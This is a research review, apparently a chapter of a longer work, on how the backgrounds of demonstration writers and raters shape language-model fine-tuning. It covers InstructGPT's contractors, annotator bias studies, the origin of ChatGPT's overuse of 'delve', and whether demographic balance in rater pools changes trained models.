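Running that experiment would require finding out who the writers are and what they believe. Developers have seldom published even who the writers are. Most public information comes from a few projects between 2021 and 2023, when people still wrote many of the demonstrations.

### The InstructGPT contractors

Ouyang and colleagues sent their contractors a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 of about 40 replied. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35. Seventeen had a university degree, including seven with a master's, and there were about as many women as men.

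The researchers' summary, "the US or Southeast Asia", is a little imprecise. Judging by the percentages, 18 people gave a nationality. Four were Filipino, four Bangladeshi and three American, and the other seven were each from a different country. Bangladesh is in South Asia, but the ethnicity question seems to have had no South Asian option, and ten respondents chose "Southeast Asian".

The published survey results cover gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not politics or religion, which would matter more for a question about abortion. The same team wrote the demonstrations and rated the answers, so the survey can't show whether the people who did most of the writing differed from those who did most of the rating.

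### Hiring people who agree with the researchers

OpenAI found its candidates through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data work. It then judged them on four criteria. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI couldn't legally hire by demographic group, so it used this last question to cover a range of groups indirectly.

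The researchers used soft cutoffs of about 75 percent agreement on flagging and ranking and an average score of 6 out of 7 for writing, but made the final choice subjectively.

Three of the four criteria thus measured candidates' agreement with the researchers' own judgment. This can exclude careful candidates whose values differ from the researchers'. Suppose a ranking test has 100 comparisons. In 60 of them one answer is plainly better, and any careful candidate agrees with the researchers 90 percent of the time. The other 40 depend on values, such as whether a blunt answer about religion is honest or rude. A candidate who shares the researchers' outlook agrees with them on 80 percent of these and scores 54 + 32 = 86. An equally careful candidate with a different outlook agrees on 40 percent, scores 54 + 16 = 70, and misses the cutoff.

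With only 20 value-laden comparisons, the second candidate would score 80 and pass. How strongly such a test filters for outlook therefore depends on its share of value-laden questions. It is also reasonable to require some agreement, since a person who can't recognize a threat or a slur will do the job badly. But a single percentage measures both care and outlook, so the tester can't tell from a low score whether the candidate was careless or had a different outlook.

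The writing test selects for values more directly. If one candidate answers a question about euthanasia with a firm argument and another sets out the main positions, the researchers are more likely to hire the one whose approach they grade higher, and whoever they hire writes the demonstrations.

The screening may have mattered less than this arithmetic implies. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same suppliers without the screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened contractors did. Its members also agreed with one another slightly more, 77 percent of the time compared with 73 percent, so the screening hadn't produced an unusually like-minded team. But few of the prompts were sensitive, and the second group rated answers without writing any demonstrations, so nobody knows how differently unscreened writers would have answered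 the question about euthanasia.

### A few people, much of the data

The number of people on a project can be misleading, because they seldom do equal amounts of work. WebGPT was an OpenAI model from 2021 that searched the web and answered questions with references. Each demonstration was a whole session in which a person searched, read, collected quotations and wrote an answer. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) reported in *WebGPT* that 56 contractors, most with at least an undergraduate degree, supplied about 6,200 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons, and that five of the contractors provided about half of the data.

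A standard way to express such concentration is the effective number of contributors,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the data that person $i$ supplied. If all 56 had contributed equally, the effective number would be 56. If five people supplied 10 percent each and the other 51 about 1 percent each, it falls to about 18. Any unevenness within the two groups would lower it further, so 18 is roughly the upper limit. In other words, the dataset's average habits and opinions depend on chance in hiring about as much as those of 18 equal contributors would.

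Nakano and colleagues gave this figure for demonstrations and comparisons together, so the writing alone may have been either more or less concentrated. There is no such figure for InstructGPT. Its roughly 115 sensitive SFT prompts average about three per contractor, but one person could easily have answered a third of them.

Recruiting far more people reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. OpenAssistant was a volunteer project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote both sides of conversations in 35 languages, labeled one another's messages and ranked one another's answers (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*). But a few heavy users supplied a significant share of the data, and the researchers warned that these users' values were probably over-represented.

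Of the 270 volunteers who answered a survey, 89 percent were men, and the median age was 26. The project had announced the survey on Discord, a chat platform, so the survey mostly reached active members. Spanish was the second most common language after English because well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning had promoted the project.

OpenAssistant gave its writers a reason to please its raters. Volunteers earned points and places on a leaderboard. An answer earned more points if other volunteers ranked it highly, and could lose points if they voted it down. A volunteer who wanted to climb the leaderboard had to write what this rather young and male community liked. Raters' tastes could therefore enter the example answers before any reward model existed.

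Of the people who held test conversations with an early Google chatbot, 56 percent were between 25 and 34, and 91 percent had a college degree. But these people wrote the user's side of the conversation. Other crowdworkers corrected the chatbot's replies by hand, which is closer to writing demonstrations, and the figures Google published don't cover them.

### Traces of individual writers

Concentration matters more if a model picks up the habits of particular people. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested whether this happens, using three datasets of questions and sentences written by crowdworkers. Workers wrote multiple-choice science questions for OpenBookQA and questions about everyday knowledge for CommonsenseQA. For MNLI, they read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers trained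 BERT, a small language model by today's standards, to give the right answers.

In their first test, they added to each example a code for the worker who had written it. The model's accuracy rose on all three datasets, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could have been due to chance. The code helped, presumably because workers had habits in how they worded right and wrong answers.

They then removed the code and trained the model to predict the author from the text. They scored its predictions with F1, which penalizes both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 for the five most productive CommonsenseQA workers. The score was 0.8 for one person who had written 24 percent of OpenBookQA. On MNLI, every score was below 0.5.

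The third test held out all the examples by five less productive workers, trained the model on everyone else's and compared the result with an ordinary random split of the same size. The researchers repeated this with five different groups of workers for each dataset:

| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Accuracy without and with the writer's code | Change in accuracy on unseen writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
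| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% and 56.4% | −23.3 to −12.4 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% and 55.3% | −9.5 to +6.5 points |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% and 84.5% | −4.6 to +2.5 points |

On OpenBookQA, the model had partly learned its writers' habits instead of the task. The unseen workers might just have written harder questions, so Geva and colleagues ran a further check with the most productive workers. They moved 10 to 30 percent of a worker's examples into the training data while keeping its total size constant. Accuracy on that worker's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, whereas a few more examples should have made little difference if the questions were just hard. Accuracy barely changed on MNLI, which is much larger and less dominated by a few people.

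The study found traces of wording in short test questions, and BERT was choosing among fixed answers, so it doesn't show that a chat model absorbs a writer's opinions. But supervised fine-tuning copies opinions along with phrasing, and a model can connect either with a subject without the writer's name. If one contractor wrote most of the demonstrations about religion, a model could learn to talk about religion the way that contractor does.

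Geva and colleagues recommend testing models on examples by people who wrote none of the training data. A developer of a chat model could keep all the demonstrations by a few writers out of training, then check how well the model predicts them on each topic. If it did poorly only on contested topics, that would suggest it had learned the outlook of the particular writers it was trained on.

### Why Meta shifted effort to rating

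Uneven writing was one reason Meta gave for putting more of its effort into ratings when it trained Llama 2, a family of chat models released in 2023. Even skilled writers varied a great deal, and a model trained on their answers learned from the worst as well as the best. Imitation also couldn't teach the model to write better than the best writers. Meta's researchers thought that people differ less when they compare two answers than when they write one. They had also found that their fine-tuned model's answers were often about as good as the ones people had written, so paying for more writing seemed a poor use of money.

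WebGPT had given some support to the argument about the ceiling. Nakano and colleagues expected that imitation alone would not take a model far beyond its demonstrators. Their best model produced 64 answers to each question, and a reward model picked one. People preferred the chosen answer to one written by a demonstrator 56 percent of the time.

OpenAssistant's results were less encouraging. Its models trained with reinforcement learning beat those trained only to imitate example answers on some benchmarks but not on others. Its volunteers had ranked answers written by other volunteers, whereas InstructGPT's raters ranked answers by models. Kilcher and colleagues suspected that ranking human answers was part of the reason for the mixed results, since their reward model was trained to score people's writing but then used to score a model's.

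Meta's reasons for shifting effort to ratings are good for matters of quality. It helps if raters can steer the model away from wrong dates and muddled explanations. On a contested moral question, though, differences among writers may reflect disagreement rather than error. Shifting effort to ratings then reduces the influence of dissenting writers as well as careless ones, because preference optimization tends to make a majority view more dominant.

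### Who taught ChatGPT to say "delve"?

The best-known attempt to trace a habit of chat models to particular workers concerns the word "delve". In April 2024, the Nigerian news site TheCable reported that Nigerians were berating Paul Graham, an American author, for claiming that only ChatGPT used the word. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) cites the episode. A week later, Alex Hern suggested in the Guardian that the habit came from outsourcing. AI companies outsource work on their models to Africa, and words like "delve" might be more common in the English of those workers, such as Nigerian English.

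This could have happened in two ways. The model might have imitated writers who often used "delve" in their demonstrations. Or raters might have preferred answers that contained the word. Even a slight preference could have been enough, because preference optimization can magnify it.

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million abstracts of medical papers and found 21 words that ChatGPT overused and whose use had jumped since 2020 for no obvious reason. The use of "delves", for instance, rose from 0.21 to 14.38 per million words between 2020 and 2024.

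They then looked for the same words in the International Corpus of English, a set of text collections from different countries, and found no variety of English in which the words were especially common. This is only weak evidence against Hern's suggestion, because most of the collections contain about a million words each. In the 2020 abstracts, "delve" appeared 0.58 times per million words. At that rate, a collection would contain one instance or none. If Nigerians used the word five times as often, a collection would contain about three, too few to distinguish from chance. The more common words on the list allow a better test, but the collections are still small.

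Another objection is that writers who passed on their dialect should have passed on more than a few words. Nigerian and Kenyan English, for example, mostly follow British spelling, yet *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) examines a structural bias toward American English across the stages of building a model. This objection isn't decisive either, because guidelines that required American spelling could explain the difference.

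To test whether the words came from raters' preferences, Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between pairs of abstracts, one with several of the 21 words and one with none. When an abstract's first sentence contained "delve", participants tended to choose the other abstract. They showed no significant preference in the remaining pairs. By then, in 2024, "delve" was notorious as a sign of AI writing, so participants may have disliked a word that raters had liked two years earlier. Juzek and Ward had also instructed ChatGPT to include certain words when it wrote the abstracts, which probably made them worse.

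Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, designed a better experiment. They used two versions of a small Llama model, one pretrained and one further trained for chat, to continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts. The chat version used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the pretrained version, and "underscore" 125 times, compared with 4. The researchers then generated many versions of the same abstracts and chose 30 pairs. The two versions in each pair were similar in length, but one had many of the words that the chat version used much more often, and the other had few. They recruited 400 people to choose between the paired versions, all from countries in the Global South where English is widely used and 90 percent of them in Africa. They excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks. The rest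 picked the version with more of these words in 52.4 percent of their 4,039 choices.

If that preference is real, it could have a large effect. Under the formula for preference optimization, the odds in favor of the word-heavy version are multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{0.524}{0.476}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

which is about 2.6 at a $\beta$ of 0.1 and about 120 at InstructGPT's 0.02. A model that started out producing both versions equally often would end up producing the word-heavy one 72 percent of the time in the first case and 99 percent in the second. A preference too small for any rater to notice could thus become a conspicuous habit.

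But the preference may be due to chance. The test used to claim significance treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each participant made up to 20 of them. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, but they tested its result against zero instead of 50 percent. Their figures imply a 95 percent interval of about 49 to 56 percent, which includes an even split.

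Even a solid preference wouldn't have shown that African English was responsible, because the study had no comparison group from elsewhere. Juzek and Ward list other possible explanations. Raters tend to be young, and younger people may already favor these words. Raters from any country may also treat certain words as a sign of quality when they skim unfamiliar text in a hurry.

The study also provides no direct evidence about "delve", because the researchers removed every abstract that contained it or any of 20 other notorious words. Later researchers can overlook this. For example, *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) cites Juzek and Ward for the conclusion that preference tuning, not pretraining data, is the most likely origin of words such as "delve".

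Researchers have studied the writers least. The two Llama versions differ in both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization, so the jump in the use of "nuanced" could have come from either stage. Juzek and Ward set fine-tuning aside because it wasn't known to cause overuse, a weak reason when few people have checked. Counting the words after supervised fine-tuning and after preference optimization would separate the effects of the two stages. Linking the overuse to human writers would also require the example answers and some record of who wrote them.

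Something after pretraining greatly increased the use of these words. Raters are a plausible cause for some of them, but the origin of "delve" is unknown. The evidence so far doesn't justify confidently attributing the increase to African writers or African raters.

### From crowdworkers to specialists

The people who write demonstrations have changed since these studies. Geva and colleagues examined the work of crowdworkers, who pick up small tasks online. OpenAI was already more selective in choosing its contractors. Developers now pay doctors, lawyers, scientists and programmers, usually through data companies, to write demonstrations in their own fields. Models write many of the remaining demonstrations.

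Developers mention these specialists' credentials more readily than anything else about them. Juzek and Ward complained in 2025 that all the major companies obscure how they collect human feedback, perhaps partly to avoid scrutiny of working conditions. For most commercial models, outsiders don't know how many people wrote demonstrations, where they lived, what tests they had to pass or how much of the data came from the busiest few. InstructGPT's survey of 19 people is still one of the more detailed accounts available.

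Specialists should make fewer factual mistakes, but they aren't neutral, because professions have their own norms, which differ between countries. A doctor who writes example answers about end-of-life care will probably follow their training on when to stop treatment and how much to tell the family. A user in a country where doctors handle these decisions differently can't find out whose practice the answer reflects.

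## Choosing the raters

Researchers know far more about raters than about writers. A rating is a number or a choice, so researchers can collect thousands of them from people whose age, politics and nationality they know, and then compare the groups. InstructGPT's survey does little to distinguish raters from writers, because the same team wrote the example answers and rated the model's answers.

Differences between groups' ratings can disappear or grow during training, because training turns ratings into comparisons, pools them and exaggerates the majority's lead. Finding that groups rate differently therefore doesn't show whether their differences reach the model.

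### Ratings from the United States and Germany

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) traced ratings from the people who gave them to the models trained on them. They recruited 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany, through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Each person read five exchanges, each containing a user's message related to gender and a model's reply, and rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the reply was toxic, stereotyped, helpful, emotionally aware, and sensitive and open. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 exchanges, with about three people rating each exchange.

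Many of the prompts were hostile because they came from collections researchers use to provoke bad answers. One was a question about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". The replies came from a small open model with no safety filtering. For some replies, the researchers told the model to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, or to focus on equality, so the replies varied more in outlook than a typical chatbot's would.

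Ali and colleagues then estimated the effect of each personal characteristic while holding the others constant, and allowed for the fact that some individuals rate everything more harshly. These were the clear differences:

| Judgment of the reply | Group, compared with | Odds ratio | Share of the group that agrees, if half of the comparison group does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Men, with women | 0.82 | 45% |
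| Stereotyped | Men, with women | 0.79 | 44% |
| Emotionally aware | Conservatives, with liberals | 1.27 | 56% |
| Emotionally aware | Black, with White participants | 1.44 | 59% |
| Sensitive and open | Conservatives, with liberals | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sensitive and open | Black, with White participants | 1.58 | 61% |
| Helpful | Ages 51–60, with ages 18–30 | 0.59 | 37% |

The last column restates the odds ratios in a form that is easier to picture. The paper describes the first result as men rating replies 18 percent less toxic, but the 18 percent is a difference in odds. If women were evenly divided over whether a reply was toxic, about 45 percent of men would call it toxic, which is a real but modest difference.

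The researchers estimated 70 such effects, 14 for each of the five judgments. Chance alone would produce three or four significant effects at the usual threshold, but fewer than one with a p-value of 0.01 or less. All seven effects in the table had p-values of about 0.01 or less, so most of them are probably real. Living in Germany instead of the United States made no significant difference to any of the five judgments.

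People within each group also disagreed a great deal. Ali and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement among raters and $D_e$ is the disagreement that random ratings would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1 and random rating gives 0. For toxicity, alpha was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men, and the other groups ranged from 0.33 for conservatives to 0.44 for Black participants. An alpha of 0.38 means that two women rating the same reply disagreed 62 percent as much as they would have by chance. Knowing that a rater is a woman therefore leaves most of her rating unexplained.

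### Individuals and groups

Two earlier studies found that knowing a person's group usually helps very little in predicting their ratings. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, combined five datasets in which 2,614 Americans had judged whether texts were intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive in tone. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to predict each person's rating. One version received only the text. Others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, or a number that identified the rater, or both.

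When the test texts were new but the raters were familiar, demographic details improved the predictions a little and the identifying number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the number did not improve them further. When the raters were new, demographics were almost useless.

This pattern seems odd because a real link between, say, age and offense should carry over to new people. Orlikowski and colleagues explained it by separating raters whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique from those who shared theirs with others. The gains came mostly from the unique raters. If only one rater in the data is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can learn her rating habits without learning anything about Hispanic women.

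Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared demographics with two other descriptions of a rater. One was a sample of the person's past ratings. The other was a "value profile", a short text about the person's apparent values that a language model had written after reading those ratings. The researchers trained a separate predictor for each kind of description and measured its usefulness as

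$$I = H(\text{rating} \mid \text{text}) - H(\text{rating} \mid \text{text, description})$$

where each $H$ is the average loss on ratings by people the predictor had never seen. A useful description lowers the loss, and a useless one leaves $I$ near zero.

Past ratings were the most useful. Value profiles kept more than 70 percent of the information in those ratings for the four large datasets, and demographics usually added little or nothing. The exception was OpinionQA, the American opinion survey that Liu and colleagues used to build their mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers. Political affiliation predicted people's answers well in that survey, and demographics were more useful than value profiles.

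Researchers released another dataset, DICES, in 2023 to study disagreement about the safety of conversations with chatbots. It has unusually many raters per conversation, so a difference between groups can't come from their having seen different conversations. According to *The PRISM Alignment Project* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), about 70 people from the United States and India rated each of the 990 conversations in the larger of its two parts. In the other, about 120 Americans, balanced by gender, ethnicity and age, rated each of 350 conversations.

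Sorensen and colleagues sorted the raters in the larger part into two clusters by value profile. The clusters alone kept 60 percent of the usable information about raters and predicted ratings better than country did. They differed mainly in tolerance. One cluster put up with offensive language and had a narrow idea of toxicity, while the other reacted strongly to negativity and possible harm. With four clusters, every demographic group was spread almost evenly among them. In OpinionQA, by contrast, one cluster consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives.

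Demographics predict some kinds of judgment but not others. Politics predicts political opinions, but country and gender are weak predictors of whether a person minds swearing. Orlikowski and colleagues had no data on their raters' politics, so their result isn't evidence against balancing raters politically.

These findings also conflict less with those of Ali and colleagues than they appear to, because a real difference between groups can be of little or no help in predicting individuals' ratings. Suppose that 50 percent of women and 45 percent of men call a reply toxic, and that there are equal numbers of women and men. Someone guessing each rating without knowing the rater's gender should always guess "not toxic", and will be right 52.5 percent of the time. Knowing the gender doesn't improve this, because "not toxic" is still the better guess for men, and either guess is right half the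 time for women. On Sorensen and colleagues' measure, gender would provide about 0.002 bits of information, out of nearly 1 bit of uncertainty per rating.

However, a reward model usually learns from the whole pool of ratings, without information about who gave each one. A pool made up only of men would have a slightly different average. Poor prediction of individuals' ratings therefore doesn't rule out an effect on training, but it suggests the effect will often be small.

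### Equal averages

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found even smaller differences between groups. They turned items from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 everyday dilemmas. For each dilemma, ten of the 550 raters chose the better of two actions, making about 23,000 choices in total. In one dilemma, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten raters advised waiting.

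Women and men both chose the more assertive action 49 percent of the time and the impulsive action 42 percent of the time. Women chose the empathetic action 41 percent of the time, and men 43 percent. American and English raters differed by at most 4 points on each of the four traits in the study. One of the largest gaps was between the youngest raters, aged 18 to 34, who chose the empathetic action 47 percent of the time, and the older age groups, who chose it 41 or 42 percent of the time.

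This is good evidence that no group in the pool was much more assertive or impulsive overall than another, but weaker evidence that the groups made the same choices. If men preferred confrontation at work and women preferred it in the family, both could choose the assertive action 49 percent of the time and still disagree on most of the dilemmas. Ten raters per dilemma are too few to check this. Nearly all the raters also came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and the dilemmas were about rumors at the office and booking holidays, not abortion or immigration.

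The regression results have the opposite weakness. They show a difference in averages, which may not produce any difference in comparisons. Suppose that group $g$ gives reply $y$ the rating

$$r_g(y) = q(y) + b_g$$

where $q(y)$ is the quality that everyone sees in the reply and $b_g$ is the group's general leniency. When training compares two replies, the leniency cancels out:

$$r_g(y_1) - r_g(y_2) = q(y_1) - q(y_2)$$

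If men rated every reply half a point less toxic than women did, both groups would rank the replies in the same order, and a model would learn the same thing from either ranking. A group's views can change the ranking only if the gap between groups is larger for some replies than for others, for instance if conservatives find a religious condolence warm and liberals find it presumptuous. Neither study estimated how often this happens.

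### Groups also choose the questions

In most of these studies, everyone rated material from a common pool, whereas chatbot users decide what to ask. Kirk and colleagues let participants do the same for the PRISM dataset, which they collected in late 2023. They recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, including samples from Britain and the United States matched to each country's census by age, gender and ethnicity. Participants first answered a survey about themselves and about how a model should behave, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models.

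The researchers asked each person to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected the person's values, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the researchers recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers at each later turn.

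The later turns were less informative. Two answers from one model were much more alike than answers from four different models, and participants' scores for them were also closer.

A person's background partly predicted which topics they raised. But Kirk and colleagues found that small clusters of nearly identical opening messages came from people in many different groups. Background, topic and individual taste all affected which models people preferred. Changing the raters can therefore change both the questions in a dataset and the ratings of the answers. A developer who has a balanced pool rate a fixed list of prompts captures only the differences in ratings.

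The researchers also simulated what would happen if one group picked its favorite of the 21 models and everyone else had to use it. Larger and more representative groups made choices that left the population better off, with minorities gaining the most. This supports broad participation, but the simulation covered only a choice among finished models, and it doesn't show what would happen if the ratings were used to train a new one.

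Survey respondents also disagreed about something more basic, whether a model should reflect their values at all. They rated the importance of this at 54 out of 100 on average, with answers spread widely on both sides. Nearly everyone thought it important that a model be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores from 86 to 89. Many people who might join a balanced pool to represent their group's values don't particularly want a model to share them.

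PRISM's sample is broad by the standards of the field, but all the participants spoke English and worked through Prolific, and they were disproportionately White, Western and educated.

### From ratings to trained models

Ali and colleagues used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from separate groups. Each group in a comparison contributed the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the trained models' replies for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and marked each reply as emotionally aware or not.

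Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.4 points less toxic than those trained on men's. The groups' models differed only on the quality that the raters had judged. For instance, models trained on women's toxicity ratings didn't differ significantly in emotional awareness from those trained on men's, although training on everyone's toxicity ratings raised it by 6.8 points.

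Black and conservative participants had given higher ratings for emotional awareness, but the models trained on their ratings scored lower than those trained on the stricter groups' ratings. One possible reason is that lenient raters gave more replies the same high rating, and replies with equal ratings can't form a comparison. Stricter raters would then have supplied more or clearer comparisons from the same number of ratings.

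Another possibility is that GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness was closer to that of the White and liberal participants. The researchers checked its scores against those of two human experts on 50 replies and found 85 percent agreement, but they didn't ask Black or conservative participants to judge the finished models. The models trained on Black participants' ratings might well have seemed more emotionally aware to other Black users, so the scores don't show that Black raters make models less aware.

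The sample was also small. The 138 Black participants each rated five exchanges, so they supplied at most 690 ratings for emotional awareness, from a pool of 1,761 exchanges. An equal number of White participants' ratings would have covered a partly different set of exchanges, so some of the difference between the models may come from the prompts in each set. The result held across seven models, so it doesn't depend on the choice of model, but all seven learned from the same people, and another 138 Black participants might not have produced it. Training models on random halves of the ratings, without regard to group, would have shown how large a difference to expect by chance.

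Taken at face value, then, the answer to the second question is yes, and the differences were small. Choices about how to collect and process the ratings made a larger difference to toxicity than the choice between men and women did:

| Training data compared | Difference in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings or men's ratings | 3.4 points |
| Five-point ratings or yes/no ratings | 4.4 points |
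| Average rating or majority vote | 7.1 points |
| All ratings or only unanimous ones | 20.3 points |

In the comparison of scales, everyone used the five-point scale, and the researchers converted the answers to yes or no afterward, dropping the neutral ones. The result shows that discarding information has a downside, but people who faced a yes/no question from the start might have answered differently.

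The methods for handling disagreement also used different amounts of data. Keeping every rating gave 5,475 ratings on toxicity. Raters disagreed on about 85 percent of exchanges, so keeping only the unanimous ones left roughly 260 exchanges. Ali and colleagues report no test with equal amounts of data, and a model trained on so few examples would probably change less no matter whose views they contained.

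Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, because each gives one rating per exchange. Averaging reduced toxicity by 22.9 points, nearly as much as keeping all the ratings (24.2), while majority voting reduced it by 15.8. This supports the researchers' view that disagreement contains useful information. The test measured how far toxicity fell, not whose idea of toxicity the model had learned, so it doesn't show that minority views survived.

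The results also depended on the training method. Using combined ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO lowered toxicity by 15.9 points and GRPO lowered it by 2.0.

### Too little to choose from

Ali and colleagues gave their raters model replies that were sometimes written as if by a believer in patriarchy and sometimes stressed equality. Most raters see less varied replies. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a 2025 study from Meta, Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured how much this lack of variety limits what can be learned from ratings.

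The researchers began by surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. One was a standard answer from a Llama model. The researchers selected the other three by hand. Two of these took opposite sides on some dimension of values, and the third was balanced.

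Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The second runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which put individual autonomy first. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices, counting a traditional or survival answer as 0, a balanced one as 0.5, and a secular or self-expression one as 1.

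In all five countries, people's scores centered near the balanced point, with many people on each side of both dimensions. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 leading language models. In English, almost all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expression side. Only 41 percent of people scored at least as high as the lowest model scores on both dimensions. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted toward traditional and survival values.

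The spread among people is probably somewhat exaggerated. About 14 of the 20 prompts each person saw concerned these two dimensions, so a person's score on either dimension rests on perhaps seven choices. People who clicked at random would also have scattered scores. The main analysis also left out every case where a person picked the standard Llama answer, which removes some of the people who were content with what models ordinarily produce. But neither problem can explain why the models leaned so consistently to one side.

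Taubenfeld and colleagues found similarly narrow answers when they instructed 25 models to recommend a single action in their dilemmas. When people were evenly divided, one model's repeated answers still agreed with each other more than 90 percent of the time on average. Answers from ten models of different families agreed at least 83 percent of the time, so collecting answers from several companies' models adds less variety than one might hope.

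As a result, the answer a rater would prefer is often missing. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who says they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, but all four answers may be secular. When a model answered the same prompt four times independently, as is usual, only 15 percent of the sets contained an answer expressing traditional values, and 30 percent contained one expressing survival values. Making the model's choice of words more random didn't reliably help, because different wording can express the same values.

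To test how this affects training, the researchers replaced human raters with a GPT-4o judge that always chose the answer closer to a given set of values, such as traditional values. They used prompts from PRISM and trained two Llama models by several methods, including SFT and DPO. When the judge chose among ordinary answers, even the original PRISM answers from 21 models, the fine-tuned models hardly moved toward the intended values and won only about half of their head-to-head comparisons with the versions from before fine-tuning.

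The researchers then asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with a survival answer from 30 to 53 percent. Models trained on the judge's choices among these answers won about 70 to 90 percent of the time.

The judge matched human labels only 86 percent of the time on the first dimension and 78 percent on the second. But every condition used the same judge, so the improvement must have come from the answers. A rater who always applied one value would have taught a model very little from the ordinary answers, and replacing that rater with someone of a different age, religion or nationality couldn't have taught it more.

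Zhang and colleagues used the new method to build a public dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on a single prompt. A subset of 2,215 raters is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Researchers could use the dataset to repeat Ali and colleagues' training experiment with more people, more ordinary topics and answers that differ in values.

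### When balancing the pool matters

Suppose that raters choose between answers $A$ and $B$, and that a share $w$ of them belong to group 1. If a share $p_1$ of group 1 and $p_2$ of group 2 prefer $A$, the share of the whole pool that prefers it is

$$s = w\,p_1 + (1-w)\,p_2$$

Changing the balance of the pool changes $s$ in proportion to the gap between the groups. Preference optimization then amplifies the result. The table shows three cases, using a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a model that starts out undecided:

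| Prefer A in group 1 and group 2 | Pool with 20% from group 1: raters, then model | Pool with 50% from group 1: raters, then model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 45% | 46%, then 17% | 47.5%, then 27% |
| 80% and 30% | 40%, then 2% | 55%, then 88% |
| 90% and 70% | 74%, then over 99.9% | 80%, then over 99.9% |

In the first row, the gap is about as large as the one Ali and colleagues found between men and women on toxicity. Balancing the pool shifts the raters' overall preference by 1.5 points and the model's by 10, but the model favors $B$ either way. In the second row, the groups prefer different answers, so the makeup of the pool determines which answer the model gives. In the third, the groups differ by 20 points but prefer the same answer, so balancing achieves nothing.

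Demographic balance should therefore matter most on questions where groups take opposite sides and the answers being rated include both sides. Political and religious questions are the obvious examples. For these, developers should balance the pool by politics or religion as well as age and gender, though they seldom publish raters' politics or religion. For judgments about rudeness or offensive language, the DICES clusters suggest a more direct approach. A developer could have every candidate rate the same few dozen conversations, then recruit tolerant and sensitive people in suitable proportions.

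The size of the pool can matter more than its balance. If a population is evenly divided on a question, the share of 40 randomly chosen raters who favor one side will typically differ from 50% by about 8 percentage points. That is five times the effect of correcting the gender balance in the first row. A team as small as InstructGPT's would gain more from hiring another hundred people than from matching its 40 raters to the census.

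The philosophers González Barman, Lohse and de Regt argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* that raters don't each have to be balanced. They hold that people in different social positions notice different errors and blind spots, and that a nuanced model can emerge from raters who each have a clear stance.

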